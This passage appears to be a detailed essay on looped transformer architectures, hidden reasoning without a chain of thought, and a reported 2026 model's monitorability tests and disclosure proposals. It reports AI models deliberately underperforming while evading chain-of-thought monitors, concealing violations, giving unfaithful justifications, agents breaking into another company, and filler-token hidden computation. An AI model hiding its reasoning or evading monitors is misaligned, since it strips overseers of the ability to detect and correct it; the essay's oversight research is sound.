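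The project also compared open models of different depths. As *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports, a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to have twice the horizon. If the relationship is a power law, then

horizon ∝ layers^2.64

because 1.3^2.64 is about 2. Doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by 6.2. On this estimate, a cap that let a model double its depth would permit far more than double the hidden ability.

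According to a footnote to the essay, the comparison had several confounders and the team isn't very confident in the number. The footnote doesn't list the confounders, but some are easy to guess. Open models with more layers tend to have more parameters and more training data, and many are newer. At Redwood Research's estimated growth rate of 1.22 times a year, depth takes about 16 months to grow by a factor of 1.3, which is close to the doubling time that the forecasts imply. So depth and hidden ability could both be rising with everything else that improves from year to year, and a comparison across models would then show a correlation between them even if the extra layers did little. Isolating the effect of depth would take models that differ only in their number of layers.

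It is even less certain how much hidden reasoning harmful conduct requires. The essay cites only a rough estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on one sabotage test.

### Are repeated layers worth as much as new ones?

The 1.3 figure comes from models whose layers are all different, while an iteration cap limits how often a model repeats the same layers. The table below shows how much this matters for a model with a three-minute horizon that runs its whole stack several times. The middle column treats each loop as a full set of new layers. The right-hand column treats r loops as equivalent to r^0.46 different blocks, the relationship Schwethelm and colleagues measured for text prediction.

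| Loops | Horizon if loops equal new layers | Horizon at the text-prediction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 19 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 8 | 12 hours | 37 minutes |

None of these figures is a forecast. Twelve hours is hard to believe, and the 1.3 figure wasn't meant to be extrapolated that far. But the two columns already differ by more than a factor of two at two loops, so a developer would need to know which is closer to the truth before choosing a cap by its effect on hidden ability.

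The essay reasonably predicts that loops will help less than added layers, since a repeated layer brings no new knowledge or operations. But for questions that combine facts, repeating a layer can be better than adding one. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". An ordinary transformer has to retrieve John Lennon in its early layers and then Yoko Ono in its later ones. If training stored the second fact only in the early layers, the computation has already passed them by the time it has retrieved Lennon. A looped model runs those layers again and can retrieve the second fact then.

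Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 invented facts. Their models saw every fact in training, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. Ordinary models with four or eight layers could not combine those facts at all. A four-layer model that ran its layers twice, giving it the same depth as the eight-layer model, learned to combine them.

They then trained looped models on longer chains of facts. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16, and it could follow chains of 24 when run for more loops than in training. Huginn and Parcae gained little or nothing from running beyond their trained loop counts, perhaps because ordinary text and the usual benchmarks seldom need such long chains. On a task that does need them, testing a model only at its trained loop count could miss an ability that anyone can reach by raising the count.

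This worked only for models trained with more than four loops. The models' preference for the right answer grew for a number of loops and then shrank, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. In a model trained with varying loop counts, running more than 15 loops brought no further gain on the longer chains.

A better design could also let a model do more under the same cap. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that the linking fact (John Lennon, in the example above) is often readable after the first loop, but in a form that doesn't suit the next loop. Passing an ordinary token embedding along with the hidden state improved results on two-step questions.

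In contrast to these results, Huginn did poorly on maths without written reasoning, and extra loops barely helped. The essay lists the effect of each extra loop on the no-CoT horizon as an open question. Running a capable looped model through the *Think Fast* tests at several loop counts would answer it with fairly few resources.

### Dots that double a score

These figures all depend on how well the test brings out what the model can do. Results with filler tokens show how much a test can understate this. Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, placed between the question and the answer. Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots and found no benefit, which suggested that ordinary language models couldn't use filler. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later found that newer models could. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini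 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found the same in open models. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, though neither model had been trained to use it. The gains were smaller on tasks that involve looking up facts, and a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, hardly benefited.

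Filler leaves the opaque serial depth almost unchanged. Each dot gives the model another position to compute in but carries none of the model's results back to the lower layers. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. Hidden ability on this task therefore doubled with almost no change in the depth that a cap limits. This is the clearest evidence I know of against treating a bound on depth as a tight bound on hidden capability.

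Kimi K2.5 can also produce the filler itself instead of having an evaluator supply it. When it was told not to reason in words and shown some examples, it produced filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to as much as 46%.

An overseer could notice a long row of filler dots and might be able to decode the computation behind it. Brauer and colleagues translated the hidden states at the filler positions into likely words and gave the list to another language model, which identified the intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts together, the hidden states usually contained the facts but not the sum. A plan might be harder to decode this way, because it might not break down neatly into a few named values as these tasks do.

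Other details of the test can matter just as much. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplication. The model scored 90.6% with ten examples and no filler, but its score fell to nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours, partly because it stopped giving its answer in the right format. On a different server, the score without filler on the same problems was 99.3%. Stating the question twice can also help. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports clear gains in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and no losses. On one task the researchers designed, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21% to 97%.

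A low score without written reasoning may therefore mean only that the evaluator used the wrong prompt, or it may mean that the model was holding back, a possibility one commenter on the follow-up raised. It is sensible to try several prompts and fillers, run the model at the highest loop count anyone could use, and report the best result. That result is still only a lower bound on hidden ability, because someone may find a better prompt later.

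Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track depth alongside such tests, partly because nobody has settled how to elicit a model's full ability.

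## GPT-6 Astra: a frontier model with limited recurrence

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model that reportedly loops some of its layers. Until then, the question of hidden depth had concerned research models. OpenAI did not describe the architecture, and the public evidence consists of a news report, statements by OpenAI staff, the company's safety tests and some experiments by outsiders. Together these show that a model can become harder to monitor while staying fairly shallow, but they are much weaker evidence of why that happened.

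### A news report and a reply

On 1 September, two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. According to the report, as relayed in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's approach resembles the one Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn, and the company limited its use of recurrence to keep the written reasoning legible.

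Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring of written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that he didn't deny that OpenAI had used recurrent depth.

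The looping has been reported and OpenAI has not denied it, while the depth ratio is OpenAI's own claim. The number of loops, which layers repeat and how the model stores keys and values are all guesswork. Understanding AI's October article *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* presents as settled that OpenAI changed the architecture so that its models can think for longer before each token. That fits the original report but adds no detail about the design.

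A looped transformer emits a token after every set of loops and can write a chain of thought as usual, a point Raschka made about the Astra reports in particular. Some of the coverage exaggerated how much looping changes, including Kahn's incorrect claim that such a model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Raschka argued that a model that uses more loops may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but that a developer would get the same effect by making an ordinary model bigger, as OpenAI did in going from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

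### What a factor of two allows

Pachocki's statement limits depth, and many different loop counts fit under the same depth. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so suppose it had 100. Astra could then have up to 200, which would allow any of these designs:

| Layers stored | Part that repeats | Loops that make 200 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | the whole stack | 2 |
| 50 | the whole stack | 4 |
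| 60 | the middle 20 | 8 |
| 8 | the middle 4, as in Huginn | 49 |

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops. The guess assumes that the stack without loops is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep, and that the total depth with loops is close to the limit. It also assumes that the whole stack repeats, whereas Kahn describes looping in only part of the model. The last design in the table would be a strange choice for a frontier model, but the third is plausible and has eight loops, twice the essay's highest guess.

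Nobody outside OpenAI can convert the ratio into a number of layers or operations, because GPT-4's depth is secret. A ratio to an open model such as Gemma 3 27B would have let outsiders make that conversion while keeping Astra's design just as private.

Pachocki also didn't specify whether he counted depth for each token or over a whole text. He probably meant each token, because the computation graph of any language model gets deeper with every token it writes, so a comparison with GPT-4 over whole texts would depend mostly on which model wrote more. But a bound for each token doesn't carry over to the whole text if hidden results can pass from late loops of one token to early loops of the next, as some shared caches allow. Pachocki's statement rules out such a design if by "depth" he meant the longest chain of computation that avoids readable text, but not if he meant one pass through the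 network.

Indirect evidence suggests that Astra has no route for carrying hidden reasoning across a whole text. Huginn keeps a separate cache for each loop unless someone turns on the memory-saving option. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that the company was using "neuralese", a common name for long reasoning in vectors that nobody can read. Tomek Korbak, then also at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in AI so far, and that it had not yet come. Those statements would be hard to defend if Astra had such a route. Still, OpenAI could settle the matter by explaining how the cache works.

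### Greenblatt's dial

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure about depth but noted that it would also be true of a model whose depth OpenAI could adjust and had set low for now. Pachocki described the models' depth in current use, but he didn't say how many loops OpenAI trained Astra for or promise a maximum.

Greenblatt therefore asked whether anyone could easily deploy Astra at much greater depth and get correspondingly better results, with or without a tiny amount of fine-tuning. The results from Huginn, Parcae, and You and colleagues suggest that increasing the number of loops would achieve little by itself, but that brief retraining could make the extra loops useful.

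He also asked whether the new design makes it natural to scale up depth massively in a later training run, as developers now scale up width or data. According to a literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, loop counts have so far fallen as looped models have grown. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops, and Ouro uses four. Loopie, a July 2026 model with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active per token, uses two. Loopie's developers say it overcomes a long-standing finding that, for the same compute, extra parameters help more than extra loops. According to the summary, the trend suggests that small loop counts are currently the efficient choice, but nobody has published a test at anything like Astra's scale. The summary was also compiled by an AI model, and the essay's author had read few of the papers.

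Greenblatt's remaining question was whether Astra is a large or above-trend jump in what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's own tests, published two days later, suggest that it is.

### Precedent, and the case for calm

Much of the alarm was about what other companies would do next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that OpenAI appeared to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote afterward that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Kahn found that several of the experts he covered worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI normalizing the technique.

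Pachocki had co-written a warning on the subject, the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues on preserving chain-of-thought monitoring. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to report changes of this kind. OpenAI confirmed Astra's approximate depth only after a leak.

The reaction was strong because of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Outside investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's part of the investigation, wrote that reasoning in hidden states would have greatly undermined it.

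The best argument against alarm is that a 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, since repeated weights restrict what the network can compute. Pachocki's figure reassured some critics on these grounds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the news very bad if true, then called the clarification great news because the increase in depth seemed minor.

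The comparison is weak evidence about the next model, however. In the comments on the essay, its author argues that looped models are still the greater worry. More layers make an ordinary model slower and more expensive to train, and developers cannot add depth once it is finished, so they have a reason to keep it shallow. They can train a looped model cheaply at a low loop count and hope that it generalises to a higher one, perhaps with some fine-tuning. A hidden chain of 10,000 operations is therefore much more likely to appear first in a looped model. The equal-depth reply is a good defence of Astra as Pachocki describes it, but not of looping as a direction for the industry.

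### Shorter chains of thought, and emptier ones

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, states plainly that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The detailed results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave Astra a range of tasks and had Sol act as the monitor, answering a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI varied what the monitor could read:

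- With the chain of thought alone, Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.
- With actions and final outputs alone, Astra was more monitorable than Sol.
- With everything, Astra was less monitorable at most lengths.

Most of the drop in the first case came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. At the medium reasoning setting, where the difference in length is large, Astra scored lower on almost every task. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap in scores largely closed on three kinds of task.

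The gap didn't close on two others. In one, a set of health questions, somebody's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A model can write this kind of text at any depth, so a cap on loops wouldn't prevent it. The critics of hidden depth instead predicted that a model would leave out steps because it no longer needed to write them.

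Astra's better score for actions alone is only partly encouraging. In some tasks, its final answers acknowledged the influence on them more openly. But in one task both models concealed a violation, and Astra scored better only because it hid the violation less well. Some of the other gains came from the monitor's mistakes in judging Sol.

### Control over written reasoning

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought. A typical test pairs a science question with a rule such as using only lowercase letters while reasoning or avoiding certain words. This matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep a plan out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents earlier models' poor results on such tests as good news.

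The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own version and also measured how well Astra does maths without written reasoning. The system card reports both sets of results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chains of thought that obeyed the rule (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AI Security Institute: samples that obeyed the rule | – | 48% | 93% |
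| UK AI Security Institute: maths time horizon without a chain of thought | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Short chains are easier to control than long ones, and Astra writes short ones. This alone would have raised its score, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. The increase held across all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of rule. The two organisations' percentages aren't comparable, but both rose substantially.

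Further tests, in which OpenAI told the models to misbehave and avoid detection, showed how this control could weaken monitoring. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the cases in which Astra deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. In one test, simply telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought made it write much less. In the sabotage tests, monitors that could also see the model's actions did far better, and successful evasion was close to zero with a monitor built for the task. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which has to rank alarms by urgency, sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority.

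One result was clearly reassuring. OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems to solve alongside ordinary programming work. These problems normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant maths detected the maths every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't disguise necessary reasoning as innocent text, so the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

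That inference makes the time horizon in the table's last row very important because it suggests how big those tasks can be. The inference is also somewhat optimistic. A long plan may need written reasoning but contain few incriminating steps. A model could then write out the harmless parts and do the rest silently. The maths test couldn't reveal this because every step of an irrelevant calculation looked out of place.

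### Half an hour without writing

Using competition maths problems, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra, which is 8.6 times Sol's figure, or 3.1 doublings. Earlier forecasts implied a doubling every 13 to 17 months, and at that pace the increase would take roughly three and a half to four and a half years. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result, and that it had little time for testing. It didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

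*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* confirms the direction of the change, but its size is hard to measure. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the project's benchmarks, so they no longer show where its limit is. The baseline estimate of its time horizon is 7.2 hours, with a 95% interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper bound. Adding hypothetical harder benchmarks to stabilize the calculation lowered many of the estimates to between about 20 and 90 minutes. Even the low end of the baseline interval is several times the project's central estimate of three minutes for GPT-5.5, though that model's interval extends to 62 minutes.

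OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, but outside testers have used prompt instructions to make the model answer with no reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's tests, Astra also sometimes left its chain of thought empty without being told to.

### LatentMathBench

One of those outside tests tried to isolate step-by-step calculation. The author of LatentMathBench, an informal benchmark, suspected that Astra might be carrying hidden results from token to token through a shared cache. The benchmark generates random chains of simple arithmetic on a few variables. One example starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and continues:

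| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| b = b − d | b = 6 |
| d = a + 1 | d = 9 |
| b = b − c | b = 4 |
| c = d − b | c = 5 |
| d = d ÷ a, rounded down | d = 1 |

After 20 such steps, the model must give only the final value of d. The author checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens, then estimated the number of steps at which each one was right half the time. Astra managed about four times as many steps as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as many as GPT-4.

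The author later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing all the steps, at least in long chains with only one variable, and posted a correction. Division makes such shortcuts possible because it destroys information. In the last line of the table, any value of d from 8 to 15 would have given 1, so a model that got d slightly wrong earlier could still get the right result. Dividing one random digit from 1 to 9 by another and rounding down gives 0 or 1 three-quarters of the time.

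Two new versions of the test avoid this. One only swaps the values of variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, all of which can produce any value. Every model did worse on them, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others. The author considers the bitwise version the best test of serial calculation and thinks the original measured a mixture of serial and parallel work.

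In the 20-step example, nine steps have no effect on the final value of d, because later steps overwrite their results or never use them. The longest chain among the other 11 in which each step depends on the one before is eight steps long, so a model that processed the example efficiently would need eight rounds of calculation, not 20. Even chains with no wasted steps can allow shortcuts. A series of swaps is a case of the group composition problem that Xu and Sato studied, in which a small model handled 64 operations in six loops by combining them in pairs. With that method, tripling the number of swaps adds only one or two rounds.

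LatentMathBench supports its author's more modest conclusion that the depth of the computation graph is a poor guide to how much serial work a model can do silently. By Pachocki's account, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, yet it completed seven times as many steps on the original test. The results don't show that Astra uses a shared cache, because better use of the same layers or more efficient shortcuts could produce the same numbers.

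### Capability or architecture?

OpenAI attributed the fall in monitorability to Astra's greater capability. It wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the content of the chain of thought. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models, and that the rise accompanied better performance without a chain of thought. Korbak claimed more broadly on X that the whole drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not architecture.

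Capability and architecture overlap as explanations, because developers add loops to make a model more capable. If looping lets Astra work out more before each token, it needs to write less, and its shorter chains of thought give a monitor less to examine. It could therefore be accurate to attribute the whole decline in monitorability to capability, even if looping had produced all of that capability.

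Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three causes. First, OpenAI's models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. The company has tried never to supervise the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there, but it often has to supervise messages, and the boundary between the two has blurred. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training has made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Pachocki does not list looping as a cause.

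In November OpenAI published a fuller study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It reports that models do better without a chain of thought when pre-training makes them better at predicting text, and also after "some architectural changes". The summary doesn't specify which changes matter or how much. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls performance without a chain of thought and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

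This agrees with the system card, whose denial covered only controllability. It makes Korbak's broader claim hard to defend, because most of the drop in Astra's score came from chains of thought that were short or missing, and a model that can do more without writing has less need to write. Inc. Russia, which describes the study as covering models from GPT-5 to Astra, also reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning weren't better at evading monitors. A high controllability score is therefore a warning, but it doesn't by itself show that a model can evade monitors.

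No public evidence shows how much of Astra's improvement is due to depth, which could account for all, some or none of it. In the comparison of open models with different numbers of layers, time horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers, though that figure is unreliable. At that rate, the 8.6-fold increase in time horizon from Sol to Astra would take roughly 2.3 times as many layers. Pachocki's statement presumably covers Sol too, so Astra could be anything from no deeper than Sol to four times as deep. If repeated layers help only as much as they do in text prediction, the same increase would take about six loops of an otherwise identical stack, more than the three or four guessed in the essay.

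Astra differs from Sol in its pre-training, its reinforcement learning and probably its size, as well as in any looping, so comparing the two finished models can't isolate the effect of looping. It would help to run Astra on the same tests with one loop fewer and one loop more, which should be easy for OpenAI. But a model can do badly at an unfamiliar loop count for reasons unrelated to lost depth, as Huginn and Parcae did, so this test would probably exaggerate the effect of looping. A better experiment would be to train two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, then compare how much they write and how well a monitor can follow it.

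If Pachocki's figure is right, OpenAI kept hidden depth within a modest multiple of an older model's, but monitorability still fell substantially in one generation. Whatever the cause, a low limit on depth was not enough to keep the written reasoning as informative as before.

### A limit without a number

OpenAI has also promised a different kind of limit. In the system card, it says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo notes that the company doesn't explain how it would define this limit. It could apply to a monitor's success rate, to controllability or to what the model can do without writing, and Astra's results on these differ widely. Even on a single measure, the score depends on whether the monitor sees the model's actions and whether the model is trying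 to avoid detection.

A limit on monitorability has an advantage over an iteration cap because it would apply whatever made the reasoning less informative, including reinforcement learning, whose effects no cap on loops can prevent. But outsiders can check a limit only if they know the threshold, the test and the consequence of failing it. OpenAI said it would share more about its approach in the coming months. In his essay, Pachocki writes that the company will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, and that he expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring.

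The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, gave an early indication of how tight the limit is. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was in some tests better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Without a definition of the limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI released the model because the limit lies below this level of monitorability or because the company thinks it has other evidence of good behaviour.

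Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had been raising concerns about monitorability, Understanding AI reports. Korbak and Balesni had both publicly supported Pachocki's statement about depth in September, when outsiders had little other evidence. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

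Keeping models readable also costs money, though a company can do it without changing the architecture. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research which found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, and a company that answers millions of requests would have to pay for the extra text every time.

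## Redwood Research's disclosure proposal: making a depth limit checkable

When Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, outsiders could not verify it. Nine days later, on 10 September 2026, Redwood Research proposed a way for AI companies to make such claims checkable. Under the proposal, which sets no maximum depth, companies would regularly disclose how much hidden reasoning and hidden communication their architectures allow, share their evidence about monitorability, and publish a policy on how they weigh monitorability against performance.

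### Which models and which numbers

The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside a company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes the company may never release, because the aim is to learn how architecture affects monitorability, and a bad design is easier to abandon at that stage. Tools that only generate images would be exempt. Small experiments below the capability threshold would also be exempt, so a company could work on looping for years before it had to report a depth. To make early work visible, Redwood Research also wants companies to report roughly what share of research compute and how many researchers they devote to architectures that could hide more reasoning.

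For models above the threshold, a company would publish the approximate distribution of opaque serial depth. Ideally this would include the largest depth of any model that gets more than trivial use, and the depth of the models that its own staff use widely. The company would also publish its method and apply it to open models for comparison. If it finds a way to represent its own network as a shallower circuit, it would have to do the same for the open models. Without that rule, a company could appear to halve its depth just by switching methods, as the two published figures for Gemma 3 27B show.

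Sheffield and colleagues say that no open model that reasons in ordinary text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and that they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A reported depth of 100,000 would therefore strongly suggest that a company had switched to a different kind of architecture.

A depth measurement can miss hidden communication between models. If one agent passes part of its KV cache to another, the second agent receives information that nobody can read, but the longest chain of computation hardly grows. Under the proposal, companies would therefore also disclose whether their agents exchange vectors, share memories stored as vectors or receive parts of each other's caches. Sheffield and colleagues would add a note on training data, because a shallow model that learns from a much deeper one could inherit some of its dangers.

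A company could instead, or in addition, report what its models can do without a chain of thought. Models' overall scores and their scores without written reasoning would be compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Suppose the two scores rose by equal amounts in past models. If a new design raised the overall score by 10 points but the score without written reasoning by 20, its hidden ability would have grown much more than its general improvement explains. Evaluators would fine-tune each model on similar tasks before testing it, so that a badly chosen prompt doesn't make it look weaker than it is.

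### Checking the figures without seeing the design

Redwood Research thinks an outside evaluator could check the depth limit without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to tell the evaluator if the company has misreported something. For example, the evaluator could separately ask several engineers what the highest loop count in use is and whether early loops can read results from later ones. To deceive the evaluator, the company would need everyone who knew the truth to give the same false answers.

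Interviews are better at exposing lies than mistakes. An evaluator who never sees the calculation can't tell whether an honest engineer left out a route through a shared cache. The published method would have to specify such choices, because they can change the result as much as the treatment of blended tokens does.

The process also depends on employees feeling free to talk. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Understanding AI reports that Balesni, too, was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A company that wanted credible verification would therefore need to state in writing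 what its staff may disclose.

Evaluators would get much fuller access to the evidence about monitorability. Companies would ideally run stress tests to see whether a model can learn to reason, or communicate with other models, in ways that monitors miss. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings without trade secrets. This would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture or training method produced a much deeper model.

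The policy document would explain which architectures the company considers risky, how it would recognise them, and what test results would persuade it that a risky-looking design is harmless. A company could include an iteration cap there, although the proposal doesn't require one.

### One model with several depths

A looped model complicates such a report because its depth depends on how many loops it is set to run. For example, a company might run the hypothetical looped version of Gemma 3 27B at two loops for 90% of requests and at six for the rest. The same model might perform well at up to eight loops and, after brief retraining, make good use of 16.

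| What the company reports | Loops | Depth relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth in use | 2.4 | 2.4× |
| Largest depth in use | 6 | 6.0× |
| Largest depth at which the model works well | 8 | 8.0× |
| Largest useful depth after brief retraining | 16 | 15.9× |

All four figures apply to the same weights. The proposal asks for the largest depth in use, but it doesn't define how much use counts as more than trivial. If a research team ran the model at 32 loops on a few important problems, those runs might not count, even though hidden planning in them could matter more than in millions of routine requests.

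Sheffield and colleagues would also find it informative to know the largest depth that is feasible and performs well. Finding this depth requires testing the model at loop counts that nobody uses, and it varies with the task, as it did for Huginn. A graph of performance against loop count on several kinds of task would be more useful than a single number.

The last row of the table is the figure Greenblatt wanted for Astra. You et al. taught an ordinary model to loop with fairly little retraining, so his question isn't far-fetched. But the result depends on how much retraining counts as light. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they all used the same retraining budget, such as a fixed share of the original training compute. An easier disclosure would be the range of loop counts used in training, since Parcae and Huginn stopped improving at roughly those counts.

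An operator can triple a looped model's depth between two reports by changing one setting, without any new architecture or training method to prompt an extra review. A company's policy could therefore require a review whenever the maximum loop count goes up.

### Should a rule limit the design or the result?

Disclosure doesn't settle what a company should do if the figures look bad. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggests a rule in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a 2026 online discussion. He argues that companies' risk assessments depend mainly on the claim that their models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. He thinks hidden reasoning is dangerous almost entirely because it could make that claim false.

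His rule would let a company use a model internally only if the model fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when evaluators try their best to get it to succeed. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including tools that read hidden states. If a model didn't pass, the company could improve its monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor. The rule applies regardless of why a model is hard to monitor, so a looped model could pass if people learned to read its loops, and a model that reasons in text would not pass if the text stopped being useful for monitoring.

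Hubinger thinks the hardest part to specify is the effort to bring out a model's ability. Training the model directly to beat the monitor works as a test for now, but he thinks it will eventually be too demanding. He would prefer a test that puts about as much pressure on the model to evade monitors as its normal training realistically does.

The main reply came from a participant who wanted companies to promise not to train models that reason in vectors. This person argued that by the time anyone can test a finished model, many people have spent months on it and have strong incentives to release it, so they would dispute the test methods every time. Retraining would be so expensive that the company would probably just fine-tune the model to "fix" monitorability, and then people would argue about whether that had worked.

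OpenAI's results for Astra leave a lot of room for such disputes. A purpose-built monitor that saw the model's actions let almost no sabotage through, but one that read only the chain of thought missed most deliberate underperformance. A company that wanted to deploy the model could cite the first result, and a critic could cite the second.

The same participant objected that sabotage tests cover only behaviour that testers already know to look for, whereas a written chain of thought can also reveal things nobody expected. A model could therefore pass every test even if its overseers had lost that source of information. Some people also think that reasoning in vectors makes a model more likely to develop hidden aims, which a test of whether it gets caught doesn't address.

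Hubinger answered that a design is easier to remove from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. His critic doubted that the evidence would come in time, because a new architecture might change how fast hidden ability grows without causing an immediate jump. Suppose ordinary and looped models start with a no-CoT time horizon of three minutes, and the horizon doubles every 15 months for ordinary models and every 10 months for looped ones. After a year, the horizon is 5.2 minutes for ordinary models and 6.9 minutes for looped ones. Existing tests could easily miss that gap, since their margins of error are much wider. After two and a half years, the looped models' horizon is 24 minutes, twice that of ordinary models, but by then a company may have built its whole training process around looping.

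Astra doesn't fit this picture of slow divergence, because the evidence of a change arrived at once. In the UK AI Security Institute's maths tests without written reasoning, the time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. But outsiders lack evidence that the architecture caused the change, and disputes about the cause could delay a decision just as long as slow divergence would.

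An architecture rule avoids the delay because anyone who knows the planned design, the training method and the intended run-time settings can apply it before training starts. One participant thought architectures with unbounded hidden depth were less likely to become a problem than unreadable text (perhaps a 25% chance) but could become dangerous much faster. These architectures also have a precise mathematical definition, so a ban is feasible to write.

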